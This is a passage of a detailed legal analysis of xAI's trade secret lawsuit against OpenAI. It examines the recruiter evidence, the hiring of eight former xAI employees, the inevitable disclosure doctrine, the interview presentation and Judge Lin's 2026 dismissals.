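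xAI also pleaded that the two men had acted as OpenAI's agents. An agent is someone who acts on another's behalf and under the other's control, and the law can treat the agent's acts as the other party's own. Agency would have been especially useful in Li's case, because an agent doesn't have to be an employee. For Fraiture, xAI seems to have added ratification, the doctrine that a company can become responsible for an act by knowingly approving it afterwards. OpenAI's response was to admit that Fraiture worked there. Keeping an employee whom a competitor has accused of theft is some distance from approving the theft, particularly when the company denies having received anything.

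### Timing and encryption

People who take files from an employer tend to do it shortly before they leave, when they are also talking to the company that is hiring them. Any copying is therefore likely to happen close to a recruiter's calls, whether or not the recruiter asked for anything. The timing would suggest OpenAI's involvement only if it were closer than an ordinary job change can explain.

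The single day between Chen's link and Li's upload may not meet that test, because xAI had already given another reason for the date. Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* reported that xAI's earlier suit against Li tied the copying to the day he received the last of the money from his share sales. Li could have been waiting for his money and also responding to a request from OpenAI, but if the money explains the date, the date is much weaker evidence of a request.

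The timing is more striking, because two engineers dealing with the same recruiter allegedly copied source code within a week of each other. A common instruction would explain this, but both men were also leaving the same company for the same competitor at the same time, which might explain it too. A recruiter who hires AI engineers would naturally be dealing with both. xAI would have had a stronger case if it had alleged that Chen told both men something a recruiter would not normally say.

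The use of Signal also does little to distinguish the two explanations. A recruiter asking for stolen code would want a private channel, but so would an engineer hiding a job search from his employer. Encryption doesn't protect messages from someone who has access to the phone or to copies of its contents. xAI described Chen's messages to Li, so it had seen at least part of the exchange, and it cited no request for files from that part. It may not have had all the messages, and it also relied on phone calls, which leave no text. These gaps leave open the possibility of a request but aren't evidence that one was made.

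The significance of Chen's "no way!" message depends on what she was replying to. If she was reacting to news that Li had just copied his employer's code, the message would be very damaging, because it would show that someone acting for OpenAI knew about the copying before OpenAI made its offer. It would be irrelevant if she was replying to a remark about pay or travel. OpenAI answered that Chen did not know about the alleged download and that her message "could not and did not pertain to it."

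### The link and OpenAI's exhibits

OpenAI said that the link Chen sent Li led to a standard recruiting portal with documents about benefits and compensation, and that she sent an updated link with the offer a few days later. Li opened the linked folder on 24 July. According to OpenAI, he did not have permission to upload to it or download from it, and he put no source code in that or any other OpenAI folder. OpenAI reproduced Chen's emails and the portal's contents in its answer and accused xAI of deliberately omitting them, saying that xAI had access to Li's email and knew what the link was.

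If the emails are genuine and complete, they disprove the suggestion that Chen gave Li somewhere to deliver the code. But OpenAI selected them, and nobody tested them in discovery. The portal's access log and permission settings for 24 July would be better evidence of what Li could do there than a picture of its contents. However, OpenAI would have taken a considerable risk by misdescribing emails that xAI also had.

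A judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally considers only the complaint, so OpenAI could not rely on its exhibits to win. In the motion, filed the same day as its answer, OpenAI argued more narrowly that xAI had not alleged that the link allowed uploads, and had alleged nothing to counter the common-sense explanation that a recruiter was sending a candidate hiring paperwork. xAI had alleged that Li uploaded the code to his own cloud account, so even if the link had led to an empty folder with full upload rights, the complaint did not allege that he used it.

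The link could have helped prompt the copying even if OpenAI did nothing wrong. Documents about pay and benefits would suggest to a candidate that an offer was close. An engineer who had been thinking of taking files with him might well decide to copy them then, without anyone at OpenAI wanting it or knowing about it.

The link is also a problem for xAI's claim that OpenAI strung Li along until he took the code. If OpenAI's description of the portal is right, Chen was already showing Li the papers that go with an offer on 24 July, the day before the alleged upload. That suggests OpenAI was moving toward hiring him anyway, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI had decided to. OpenAI's internal records of who approved the offer, and when, would be the obvious place to check.

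### Whether the pay suggests a bargain

xAI treated the size of the offers as a sign that OpenAI was buying more than two engineers' labor. OpenAI replied that AI researchers are expensive. It quoted xAI's own statement that it had spent "immense" sums to employ the best of them, and noted that xAI had offered Li and Fraiture millions of dollars in cash and equity to keep them. A competitor trying to hire either man would have had to offer a comparable amount.

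OpenAI went further and argued that xAI would have to allege that the pay exceeded what the two men were worth without any stolen secrets. This comparison is logically right, because only the excess could be a payment for secrets, but almost any plaintiff would struggle to make that allegation in a complaint. There is no published market rate for a particular engineer, and xAI could not see the most useful evidence, which would be OpenAI's offers at that time to people with similar experience who came from elsewhere.

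The order of events helps xAI's case over Li but hurts its case over Fraiture. Li received his offer after the alleged copying, so it could have been a reward if OpenAI knew what he had done. Fraiture accepted his offer before he allegedly copied anything. His pay could still have been a reward for copying he had promised to do, but xAI would need some indication of that promise.

OpenAI also said that it tells employees it does not want other companies' confidential information, and that it requires new employees to agree not to bring any. This evidence of official policy makes an openly authorized scheme less likely, but it is weaker evidence against the possibility that one recruiter or manager said something different in private. Even a company that wanted a competitor's secrets would probably use the same forms.

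### Why facts that fit both accounts are not enough

The recruiter messages, the shared link and the job offers are each about as likely if OpenAI was simply recruiting as if it was arranging a theft. Taken together, they still don't make theft much more likely, because a competitor recruiting a well-paid engineer would normally use private messages, documents about pay and a large offer, all within a few weeks.

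The appeals court whose decisions bind Lin addressed this situation in *In re Century Aluminum* (2013), a securities case. When there are two possible explanations and only one leads to liability, a plaintiff cannot rely on facts that fit both. It must offer something more, such as facts "tending to exclude the possibility that the alternative explanation is true." Lin quoted that rule in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's June 2026 *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* when discussing a different part of xAI's evidence, but the recruiter evidence has the same weakness. Because the facts need only "tend" to exclude the innocent explanation, a plaintiff doesn't have to disprove it before discovery, only to allege something that makes it less likely.

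In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI relied on three decisions by other judges in the same federal district. Lin did not have to follow them, but they show how her colleagues had treated similar evidence.

OpenAI compared Chen's link with the supplier contacts in *CleanFish v. Sims*, which the court had thought could have an innocent explanation. The comparison is fair, since suppliers normally keep in touch with their customers' staff and recruiters normally send documents to candidates. But *CleanFish* concerned whether the suppliers knew of a theft, while xAI made the bolder claim that OpenAI had asked for one.

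*Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. v. Tarantino* is closer on the question of pay. The plaintiff argued that a competitor's pay structure gave departing employees a financial incentive to bring trade secrets with them. The court did not accept that as a substitute for facts about an instruction to do so, particularly because the incentives appeared "facially rational," meaning that they made ordinary business sense. A high salary for a scarce specialist makes ordinary business sense too. If a general incentive were enough, a company could face a claim whenever it paid new staff well or rewarded them for results.

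OpenAI answered the agency theory with *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, in which the court refused to treat a departing employee as a competitor's agent even though he had allegedly conspired with the competitor's chief executive. Those contacts were more suspicious than anything xAI alleged about Chen, because a chief executive can commit a company to far more than a recruiter can. The word "conspired," like xAI's "directed" and "encouraged," names a kind of wrongdoing without describing what anyone said or did.

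### Facts that would have made a difference

xAI had not alleged that a recruiter explicitly told anyone to bring confidential material, or that a job depended on delivering trade secrets. Mondaq, in its article on the February 2026 ruling, gave each as an example of what xAI could have pleaded to support an inducement claim, which doesn't require a signed agreement to steal.

Facts like these would have helped xAI because ordinary recruiting doesn't explain them. If Chen had asked Li for a named file, it wouldn't matter that recruiters often use Signal. If OpenAI had raised its offer after Li promised the code, the increase would be hard to attribute to the market for AI researchers. Less direct evidence might also have been enough. If Li had told Chen about the upload and she had then pressed her colleagues to hire him quickly, a judge could reasonably infer that OpenAI was rewarding the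 theft, even without a prior request. If Chen had sent Li a folder with upload rights and a question about Grok's code, it would also be hard to describe the folder as benefits paperwork.

Evidence of inducement may be on the phone or in the email of the person who was asked, as well as on the hiring company's computers, because the request had to reach him. Inducement differs somewhat in this respect from a competitor's use of secrets after it receives them. xAI had a court order for Li's devices, though he was not cooperating fully, and it had no comparable order for Fraiture's.

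### The February 2026 finding

Lin's first ruling on inducement concerned the amended complaint, which was broader than the original. Beck Reed Riden reported that xAI now described a "coordinated pattern" of misappropriation and alleged that OpenAI had directed or encouraged employees to disclose xAI's secrets or re-create them in their new jobs. The evidence Lin discussed on inducement was much the same as before: the meetings and messages with the recruiter, the copying and the timing.

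In a notice on 30 January, ahead of the hearing, she wrote that some former employees had allegedly downloaded confidential material before leaving, but that nothing indicated OpenAI had told or otherwise encouraged them to do so, Law360 reported. xAI's lawyers answered at the hearing that they could not get evidence of OpenAI's encouragement until discovery, and that the evidence they already had made their theory plausible.

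In her order of 24 February, Lin accepted that several employees had taken information at around the same time before leaving for OpenAI, and that two of them had been in touch with the same recruiter on an encrypted app. But she found these allegations "insufficient to support a plausible inference that OpenAI encouraged the alleged theft," according to the Daily Journal. She wrote that there was "no indication that OpenAI told or encouraged" Li and Fraiture to move the code to their own devices.

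Lin's finding concerned only the allegations in that complaint. She did not find that Chen's messages were innocent, and she did not need to examine the full exchange. She let xAI add facts, and when it amended again in March, it based its inducement theory on the interview presentation that Li had allegedly given OpenAI.

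## The pattern of hiring and the former finance executive

xAI did not treat Li and Fraiture as isolated cases. It alleged that OpenAI had "poached" at least eight of its employees in what Courthouse News quoted it as calling a "deliberate scheme." If the eight moves were parts of one plan, weak evidence about each person might add up to a stronger case against the company that recruited them.

### What xAI alleged about the eight

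OpenAI admitted hiring seven of the eight former xAI employees and withdrew its offer to the other, Li. Judge Lin discussed each person in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which gave her tentative views four days before the hearing on OpenAI's motion. Her order of 24 February reached the same result. The table groups the eight by what xAI alleged. Details of the work chats and the data center document come from Courthouse News Service.

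| Who | What xAI alleged | Lin's tentative view |
|---|---|---|
| Li | He copied source code | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Fraiture | He copied source code and a video of Musk | Nothing showed that he used them at OpenAI |
| The finance executive | He reacted with hostility when asked to sign a certificate on leaving | People have many reasons to be hostile to a former employer |
| Two employees | They kept xAI work chats on personal devices and shared information with an unnamed third party | Nothing showed that the information was a trade secret, or that they shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
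| One employee | After joining OpenAI, the person tried to open an internal xAI document on data center optimization | The attempt failed |
| Two employees | They left for OpenAI | xAI alleged no specific act by either |

The attempt to open the data center document came closest to supporting a claim against OpenAI. The employee already worked there, and xAI's data center methods were among the secrets it was suing over. An employer can be vicariously liable even for a use it forbade, if the use was at least partly for its benefit, so OpenAI's rule against bringing in other companies' information would not have been a complete defense. But the employee never got the document, so could not have used it. The employee may have only clicked an old link, though it is hard to think of a good reason for someone at OpenAI to want that document.

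In its allegation about the work chats, xAI did not show what kind of information the two employees had passed on or say who received it. Staff chats can contain training methods, but they also contain schedules and complaints about the boss. The allegation would have been serious if the recipient had been a manager at OpenAI, but sharing old messages with a friend or a reporter would not have helped OpenAI.

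Small pieces of evidence are stronger together when they support the same explanation, but these mostly don't. A common instruction would more likely have produced similar acts than a mix of copying source code, keeping old chats and being rude when leaving. According to Lin's account of the allegations, only Li and Fraiture were in touch with the same recruiter.

xAI did allege that six of the eight had taken, kept or tried to get at company information, counting the finance executive, whom it accused of taking its data center methods to OpenAI. That is a high proportion if most people leave with nothing. However, it had more reason to search the records of people who joined OpenAI than of people who went elsewhere. Without a similar search of the others, it's impossible to say whether the proportion was unusual.

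### The finance executive

After the two engineers, xAI gave most attention to a former senior finance executive. Its complaint about him concerned his knowledge of how the company built data centers so quickly. Keegan reported in *Musk's xAI sues OpenAI, alleging theft of trade secrets* that xAI called this speed its "secret sauce." The company completed Colossus, its data center in South Memphis, in 122 days.

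Competitors took an interest in Colossus. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* described a propeller plane making several passes over the building while passengers photographed and filmed it. Anything visible from the air was not secret. But a senior finance executive could know a good deal about what photographs don't show, including what suppliers charged and how xAI scheduled and paid for the work.

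xAI alleged that he had quit as part of a "corrupt bargain" to exploit its confidential information for OpenAI's benefit. It pointed to his "data center-focused position" at OpenAI, which it said overlapped with his old job. It also alleged that he had refused to sign the termination certificate that it required of departing staff. When xAI emailed him about his confidentiality obligations, he replied with an obscene insult. xAI put a screenshot of the reply in its complaint as evidence of his intentions.

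According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's amended complaint added an allegation that the executive had taken a confidential data center expansion plan to OpenAI. Lin did not mention such a plan in her January notice, discussing only his hostility to the request for a certificate.

OpenAI gave a very different account of his departure. It said he left because he refused to take part in or tolerate unlawful activity he had seen at xAI, and that he had recently made these claims in a demand for arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit. It said he also resigned because xAI never gave him the information or the control over its finances that his job required. According to OpenAI, he had no contact with the company while he worked at xAI and first connected with it several weeks after leaving.

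If OpenAI is right about the first contact, it could not have induced him to take anything when he left, because nobody there had yet spoken to him. His phone and email records would be an easy way to check this, but the case ended before xAI could demand them from OpenAI. The claim of unlawful activity is harder to assess because OpenAI did not say what the activity was, and a demand for arbitration, like xAI's complaint, is an accusation.

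The arbitration makes his refusal to sign less suspicious. Someone preparing a legal claim against an employer has good reason to be careful about signing its paperwork, and may well be angry with it too. A signature would not have been very reassuring either, since Li signed his certificate and, by xAI's account, had copied the company's source code a week earlier.

The two companies also disagreed about the executive's "secret sauce" remark. OpenAI said he was referring to the people on xAI's "data center team." If so, he was praising his colleagues, who were also free to change jobs. The team may still have used secret methods, but the remark is poor evidence that he took any.

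OpenAI said that xAI had kept the executive from information he needed, but also that access to confidential information was an ordinary part of his duties. These statements are in some tension, though both could be true if, for example, he saw the data center plans but not the full accounts. If xAI had withheld information from him more broadly, its claim that he knew enough to be worth poaching would be weaker.

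The filings do not name the executive. Their description fits xAI's former chief financial officer, but this match is an inference. Fortune (2025) reported that the finance chief joined xAI in April 2025 and left in late July, after reportedly helping to raise $10 billion and expand its data center operations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires xAI's Former CFO After Abrupt Exit From Musk's Firm* (2025), he started at OpenAI on 16 September and was to oversee billions of dollars in infrastructure spending. An OpenAI spokesperson told CFO Dive that he would support the team expanding the company's access to computing power.

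If he is the executive in the complaint, xAI was right that the two jobs had overlapping duties. But xAI sued only eight days after he started the new job, so it would have had little chance to learn whether he used its information there. The gap of about seven weeks between the jobs is consistent with OpenAI's statement about when it first spoke with him, but doesn't confirm it.

### What a cluster of departures can show

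The significance of OpenAI's seven hires is hard to judge without knowing how many people left xAI in 2025 and where the others went. xAI's list doesn't show this, because it includes only people who were leaving for OpenAI. If 20 technical staff had left that summer, seven would be over a third of them, and OpenAI would look like a strongly favored destination. If 150 had left, seven would be fewer than one in 20.

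OpenAI argued that xAI was losing people generally, but gave examples rather than a total. It said four senior people had resigned in the few months before the suit: xAI's general counsel, another senior lawyer, a founder who led its engineering teams, and the chief executive of X, the social media company that xAI owned. None of them joined OpenAI. Fortune also described the finance chief's exit as one of several prominent departures from xAI.

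These examples suggest that something at xAI was prompting people to leave, but they don't show how common it was for its engineers to move to OpenAI in particular, since most of the people OpenAI mentioned were lawyers or executives. OpenAI blamed Musk's management style, an unmanageable work schedule and doubts about the company's future. It also said that many departures coincided with incidents in the summer of 2025 in which Grok published antisemitic posts. OpenAI was not a neutral judge of why people left its competitor, but shared dissatisfaction would explain why several employees left at around the same time.

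Engineers were also moving between the two companies before the alleged campaign. Mathews (2024) reported that one of xAI's original engineers had joined OpenAI, which confirmed the move. xAI itself drew founders from competitors when it started in 2023, and at least three of them had worked at Google or Google DeepMind. If hiring several people from competitors within a short time were enough to show a campaign, those competitors could have accused xAI of the same thing. The comparison is limited because OpenAI did not claim that the founders had copied files when they left.

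xAI alleged that OpenAI had chosen these people because of "their access to particular xAI confidential information," as Law360 quoted it. They had worked on developing Grok or on data centers. That describes much of the work at an AI company, and someone who has spent a year improving a model will usually have both valuable skills and access to secrets. A company hiring for skill would often choose the same people as one hiring for secrets. An internal list that ranked candidates by which xAI files they could open would help distinguish the two motives. So would evidence that OpenAI had passed over stronger candidates who had never worked at xAI.

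### Why courts do not infer use from access

Everyone who works on a secret project has access to its secrets, so access alone is weak evidence that an employee misused them. If access were enough to support a claim, almost any experienced hire could lead to a lawsuit, and California's protection for people who change jobs would be much weaker in practice.

OpenAI supported this with four decisions from the same federal district. *Carl Zeiss Meditec v. Topcon* concerned employees who merely knew their former employer's secrets. OpenAI described the other three as extending the principle.

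In *Apple v. Rivos* (2023), Apple sued a chip start-up that had hired some of its engineers. The court held that an engineer's "mere possession" of Apple's information did not support an inference that he had disclosed or used it in his new job. In *Valeo v. NVIDIA*, decided less than a month before xAI sued, the court refused to infer inevitable disclosure even though an employee had taken a document from his former employer. Both decisions were unhelpful to xAI, whose case relied partly on former employees who had allegedly kept its information.

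In *UCAR Technology v. Yan Li* (2017), which involved a different Li, UCAR alleged that former employees who had started a company in exactly the same area of technology could not help using UCAR's secrets there. The court struck those allegations from the complaint. OpenAI asked Lin to strike the paragraphs naming five of the people it had hired from xAI. It argued that the paragraphs were irrelevant and harmful, and that xAI was using them to hint at inevitable disclosure. xAI amended its complaint before she ruled.

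California state courts take a similar view. In *Hooked Media Group v. Apple* (2020), a start-up accused Apple of misappropriating its trade secrets. JD Supra explained that the state appeals court required Hooked to prove that Apple had improperly acquired the secrets or had used them, not merely that Apple knew them.

Lin applied this reasoning to Fraiture in her January notice. She wrote that holding OpenAI liable because he had copied files before he arrived would be "a hair's breadth away from imposing liability based on mere possession."

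### The argument for inevitable disclosure

The best argument for the opposite rule is that it covers secrets a person can remember. Wiggin and Dana (2020) noted that confidential information is easy to transfer or remember, which makes theft difficult to prove, and that some courts have relied on the doctrine for this reason. An executive who knows what a competitor pays for chips will find it hard to forget that figure when negotiating with the same supplier. He may not notice that he is relying on it, and monitoring software will not detect it because he has no need to download anything.

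The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond*, which a federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 1995. Redmond ran PepsiCo's business unit for all of California, with annual revenues of more than $500 million, according to the decision. He had signed a confidentiality agreement before leaving for a competitor, Quaker Oats. The appeals court upheld an order that temporarily barred him from starting the job, reasoning that he could hardly make decisions for Quaker without drawing on what he knew of PepsiCo's plans.

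xAI's finance executive is the closest match to Redmond among the eight. He was senior, he had allegedly seen plans that a competitor would value, and his new job covered some of the same ground. An engineer's source code is a less natural fit for the doctrine, since few people can memorize an entire code base, although an engineer could easily remember which training method had worked best.

Even so, the doctrine would probably not have given xAI the damages it sought from OpenAI. As Nathan and colleagues describe it, a former employer can ask a court to keep someone out of a competing job for a fixed period, such as a year. This is a precaution against future harm and doesn't establish that the new employer has already misappropriated anything. xAI was claiming damages on the basis that OpenAI had already done so.

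The doctrine also burdens employees who may have done nothing wrong. A year away from the field is a long time for an AI engineer. An employer that wants this protection can pay for it by keeping a departing employee on garden leave, as xAI did with Fraiture.

Some standards fall between the two rules. In *Bimbo Bakeries v. Botticella*, where a bakery executive was leaving for a competitor, a federal appeals court applied Pennsylvania law and asked whether there was a "substantial threat" that he would misuse secrets. Sunstein, a law firm, pointed out that this is much easier to show than inevitable disclosure. The DTSA also lets courts act against threatened misappropriation, but suspicion is not enough. According to ACC Docket's *How Employers Can Stop Trade Secret Misuse Before It Happens*, the employer must show more than generalized knowledge of its secrets or mere possession of a secret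 that the employee acquired properly.

This middle position might have fit xAI's concerns about the finance executive better than a claim that OpenAI had already misappropriated xAI's methods. He had taken a similar job and refused to confirm that he had returned everything, which could at least raise a reasonable worry. xAI would still have needed to identify something specific that he knew or had kept. Any order would have had to restrict what he did with that information, since the DTSA doesn't let courts simply bar someone from a job.

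### The order of 24 February 2026

Lin dismissed the whole amended complaint in a 15-page order. Her central point was that xAI had described its former employees' behavior, not OpenAI's. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to the Daily Journal. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quoted her as saying that xAI pointed instead to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time."

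Lin found that xAI had not adequately alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used the secrets, or encouraged Li or Fraiture to take them. She rejected the vicarious liability theory because xAI had not alleged facts showing that anyone used its secrets while working for OpenAI. The campaign theory also failed because, Courthouse News Service reported, she found that the allegations about the other six did not support a claim, whether considered individually or together.

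xAI's remaining claim, under California's unfair competition law, also failed because it depended on the alleged misappropriation. xAI had tried to give it a separate basis by arguing that poaching the employees was itself anticompetitive. In her January notice, Lin answered that all of xAI's allegations about poaching concerned hiring people to get its secrets, and that it had given no other reason why the hiring harmed competition. An allegation that OpenAI had hired engineers it had no work for, just to keep them from xAI, would have been a different kind of claim. xAI had instead alleged that OpenAI wanted these people for what they knew.

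Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) reported that OpenAI welcomed the decision and called the suit "baseless." The dismissal was not final, and Lin gave xAI until 17 March to correct the problems she had identified. Mondaq noted that xAI needed further permission to add new claims or parties, which would include naming Fraiture or the finance executive as defendants.

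xAI dropped the unfair competition claim when it amended. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's June order, Lin described xAI as defending two theories of misappropriation, both about Li: that OpenAI had induced him to misappropriate secrets, and that he had disclosed them in a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him.

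## The interview presentation and the second dismissal

xAI alleged that Li, while still working at xAI, gave OpenAI a presentation containing confidential material as part of his recruitment. This was xAI's only allegation that its secrets reached OpenAI directly. If he did give such a presentation, OpenAI's staff heard the information, and it wouldn't matter that Li never became an OpenAI employee or what happened later to the source code. xAI made this allegation from the start but did not build its case around it until March 2026.

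### The allegation in the original complaint

xAI first alleged, on information and belief, that Li had shared trade secrets with OpenAI "at least during an apparent interview presentation" on 13 July 2025. That was 12 days before he allegedly uploaded the source code, so the presentation could not have drawn on that upload. The word "apparent" suggests that xAI had found some trace of a presentation and was inferring the rest.

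OpenAI denied in its answer that Li had made a presentation for an interview on Sunday, 13 July, or had shown it any slides that day. In its motion, OpenAI said that discovery would prove this "unequivocally." The denials about the presentation applied only to that date, and would be literally true if Li had spoken to OpenAI's engineers on another day. But OpenAI also denied more broadly that it had ever had access to xAI's alleged secrets, and it never had to prove any of these denials.

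OpenAI also argued that the allegation was inadequate even if the presentation took place. xAI had not said which secrets Li disclosed or who was listening, and in one passage it had called the content confidential without calling it a trade secret. OpenAI cited *Roche Molecular Systems v. Foresight Diagnostics*, a July 2025 decision in which the same federal district court found allegations about a defendant's knowledge too conclusory. OpenAI added that an interviewer would have no reason to think that a candidate was sharing things he wasn't allowed to.

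OpenAI also made a weaker argument. xAI had said that OpenAI was "unsatisfied" with the presentation, and OpenAI claimed this contradicted the idea that it had obtained secrets there. But an interviewer can hear a secret and still think the candidate did badly.

The presentation seems to have played little part in the February 2026 dismissal. In Beck Reed Riden's reading, the complaint Lin dismissed that month did not allege that OpenAI had received any of xAI's secrets.

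### The refused pause

Lin gave xAI three weeks to file a better complaint. Beck Reed Riden thought the central question was whether xAI could find facts about OpenAI's own conduct using only public information. xAI evidently had doubts too, because it asked Lin to pause the case for six months while it investigated.

Lin refused on 9 March. According to Bloomberg Law, she said that xAI should have investigated the facts sufficiently before it sued.

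The ruling was hard on xAI, whose missing evidence was probably on a competitor's computers, but xAI had chosen when to sue. The DTSA gives an owner three years to sue after it discovers, or should have discovered, a misappropriation, and xAI sued OpenAI about six weeks after finding Li's alleged copying. It could have pursued Li first, in a case where Lin had already let it seek evidence from third parties. A plaintiff that waits risks losing evidence or having a competitor use its secrets in the meantime. To reduce the first risk, Beck Reed Riden advises sending the competitor an early demand to preserve its records.

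### What xAI changed in March 2026

xAI narrowed its case to the presentation after the February dismissal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets dismissed* (2026). Besides giving up its unfair competition claim, it stopped relying on the theory of a hiring campaign. The finance executive did not disappear entirely. OpenAI complained that the new text was about him and Li, "and not on OpenAI's conduct," as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI moves for dismissal of x.Ai's amended US claim of trade secret theft* (2026).

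The main addition was an alleged motive. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, while OpenAI was recruiting Li. In its earlier suit against him, xAI had said that Grok 4 led industry benchmarks in reasoning. It now alleged that OpenAI knew its own forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also said OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Reinforcement learning means having a model attempt many problems and rewarding its better attempts. Post-training is the work done on a model after its initial training on a large body of text. Li understood xAI's techniques for both, and xAI alleged that OpenAI used his recruitment to get them.

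OpenAI answered that it did not want anyone's secrets, least of all those of a company "failing in the marketplace." But a company that is losing customers can still have a training method worth copying.

The motive has a different weakness as evidence. A company that is behind in reinforcement learning has as good a reason to interview people skilled in it as to want a competitor's methods. To tell these motives apart, a judge would need to know what OpenAI asked Li.

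### Whether OpenAI asked for secrets

On 15 June 2026, Lin held that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything. Bloomberg Law reported that she saw the new allegations as an attempt to make "routine" parts of hiring look sinister. These included asking Li about past projects and working out where in the company he would fit best.

She objected mainly that xAI "equates" asking about a candidate's experience with encouraging him to reveal the secrets he learned while gaining it. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as calling such questions "a routine part of the hiring process." She wrote that a contrary rule could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work." She had given a similar reason in February for rejecting the claim about Fraiture.

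The concern is reasonable. Almost every interview for a senior technical job includes a question about earlier work, and the interviewer doesn't control the answer. If the question alone could support a claim of inducement, a competitor could sue over nearly any experienced hire, and cautious companies would stop asking engineers what they had done.

However, Lin could avoid both that outcome and immunity for interviewers. She wrote that merely asking about past work was not enough "without more," which leaves open a claim based on a more pointed question, but xAI had not alleged one. No one had presented evidence for her to judge, although some news reports described her as finding that xAI had failed to prove its case or that there was no evidence.

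### Where liability could begin

The table lists invented questions that an OpenAI interviewer might ask an engineer from xAI. The last column is an estimate of how Lin's reasoning would apply to them.

| Question | What it calls for | Likely view |
|---|---|---|
| "Which of your past projects are you proudest of?" | Whatever the candidate chooses to tell | Routine |
| "How would you tell whether a model is learning to reason or just gaming its reward?" | General skill | Routine |
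| "What went wrong when you trained Grok 4, and how did you fix it?" | Detailed past work, some of it probably confidential | Probably routine unless the interviewer presses for details |
| "What reward settings did xAI use for Grok 4? We can't find them published anywhere." | A competitor's unpublished training recipe | Supports a claim of inducement |
| "Could you bring the training files to your next interview?" | Documents belonging to xAI | Strongly supports a claim of inducement |

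An interviewer who asks about the candidate's failures on Grok 4 is still trying to learn how well he solves problems. Liability could plausibly begin when the interviewer asks for xAI's reward settings, because that question seeks to find out what xAI did, and the answer would be nearly as useful to OpenAI if it never hired him. The remark that nobody has published the settings makes the question worse, since it shows the interviewer knows the information isn't available by ordinary means.

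How an interviewer responds to an answer can matter as much as how the question was worded. Suppose the candidate says that he can't discuss how his team fixed the problem with Grok 4. An interviewer who moves on has probably done nothing wrong, but one who replies that the job depends on the answer is pressuring him to break a duty. An interviewer who begins by telling candidates not to reveal confidential information would be in an even better position, if the later questions were consistent with that warning.

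Even asking for xAI's reward settings would not be misappropriation on its own. OpenAI would have acquired nothing if the candidate refused to answer, and the settings would not have been secret if xAI had described them in a public paper.

The question about Grok 4's failures is the difficult one, partly because xAI defined its secrets so broadly. On his first day, Li signed a confidentiality agreement that applied during and after his employment. It covered know-how, techniques and any non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. In its suit against him, xAI said that trade secrets protected nearly all of its developments, including its tuning methods. Taken literally, these definitions would prevent an engineer from saying much about his last two years of work.

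The agreement bound Li, not OpenAI. Breaking it is not necessarily trade secret misappropriation, because information can be confidential without being a trade secret. Beck Reed Riden, citing two law professors, noted that plaintiffs in AI cases tend to claim too much as secret. If a judge adopted xAI's definition, most technical interviews would become legally risky, a result Lin wanted to avoid.

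### The slide marked "confidential material"

OpenAI could also be liable without asking for anything improper if its engineers knew or had reason to know that Li was revealing secrets and the company then used them. xAI's best evidence of that knowledge was a set of slides.

According to heise online's *AI secrets*, Li had prepared a presentation whose first slide included the words "confidential material." An xAI employee said later slides contained trade secrets. xAI may have had this presentation in mind when it wrote its original complaint.

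Lin found two problems with this evidence. First, although xAI alleged that Li gave a presentation, it did not allege that he used the slides while OpenAI was recruiting him. Second, even if Li had shown the first slide, OpenAI's engineers would not have known from its wording that trade secrets would follow. The words might have referred to the nondisclosure agreement that Li signed with OpenAI when he applied, or to internal xAI information that was sensitive but not a trade secret.

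The first problem is more serious because engineers can't learn anything from slides they haven't seen, and OpenAI had specifically denied seeing any on 13 July. xAI may have avoided alleging that the engineers saw slides because it had no basis for the claim, but the omission weakened its case.

The gap in xAI's allegations supports the dismissal better than Lin's innocent readings of the label do together. A company's nondisclosure agreement usually protects what the company tells a candidate, so it would be slightly odd for a candidate to refer to it on his own slides unless it also covered his information. It's easier to believe that Li was marking internal xAI material that fell short of a trade secret, but that should still have worried anyone who saw the label. An engineer who sees "confidential" on slides by someone who works for a competitor has good reason to ask whose information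 it is, even if the label doesn't settle that.

Reports of the June order differ slightly on this part of the ruling. Stempel wrote that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed secrets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) said xAI had failed to show that Li had disclosed secrets at all. Both accounts fit the problems with the slides, since xAI had not shown that they were part of the interview or why a listener would have understood what they were.

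### Whether hearing a secret is enough

heise online reported that Lin also addressed what would follow if xAI could prove that OpenAI knew Li was passing on secrets he had obtained unlawfully. OpenAI would still not be liable for passively receiving them. It would have to have actively acquired the secrets, used them or disclosed them to someone else, and xAI had not adequately alleged any of these.

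This resembles the California rule from *Silvaco* on mere possession. An interviewer can't undo a candidate's disclosure, so without some such rule, an applicant could make a company liable simply by revealing a secret.

The rule is harder to defend if the engineers realized halfway through that they were hearing xAI's secrets and stayed to take notes. The DTSA prohibits knowingly acquiring an improperly obtained secret and does not expressly require that anyone asked for it. Another judge could decide that an engineer who knowingly sits through the remaining slides has acquired the secrets on them.

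If an interviewer had asked Li for xAI's training recipe, OpenAI could hardly describe itself as a passive listener when Li supplied it. Such a request would have helped xAI show both that OpenAI sought the secret and that OpenAI knew it should not have it.

### What a competitor's engineers can recognize

xAI's strongest reply is that the people who interview a senior AI researcher are experts themselves. They read the published research, and they know which methods their own company has tried. If an engineer who is still working on Grok explains an unpublished way of making reinforcement learning more stable, a specialist at OpenAI doesn't need a label on the slide to suspect where it came from. She would also expect him to be under a duty of confidentiality, since AI companies routinely require one. Because having reason to know is enough, it isn't a defense that nobody mentioned the word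 "secret."

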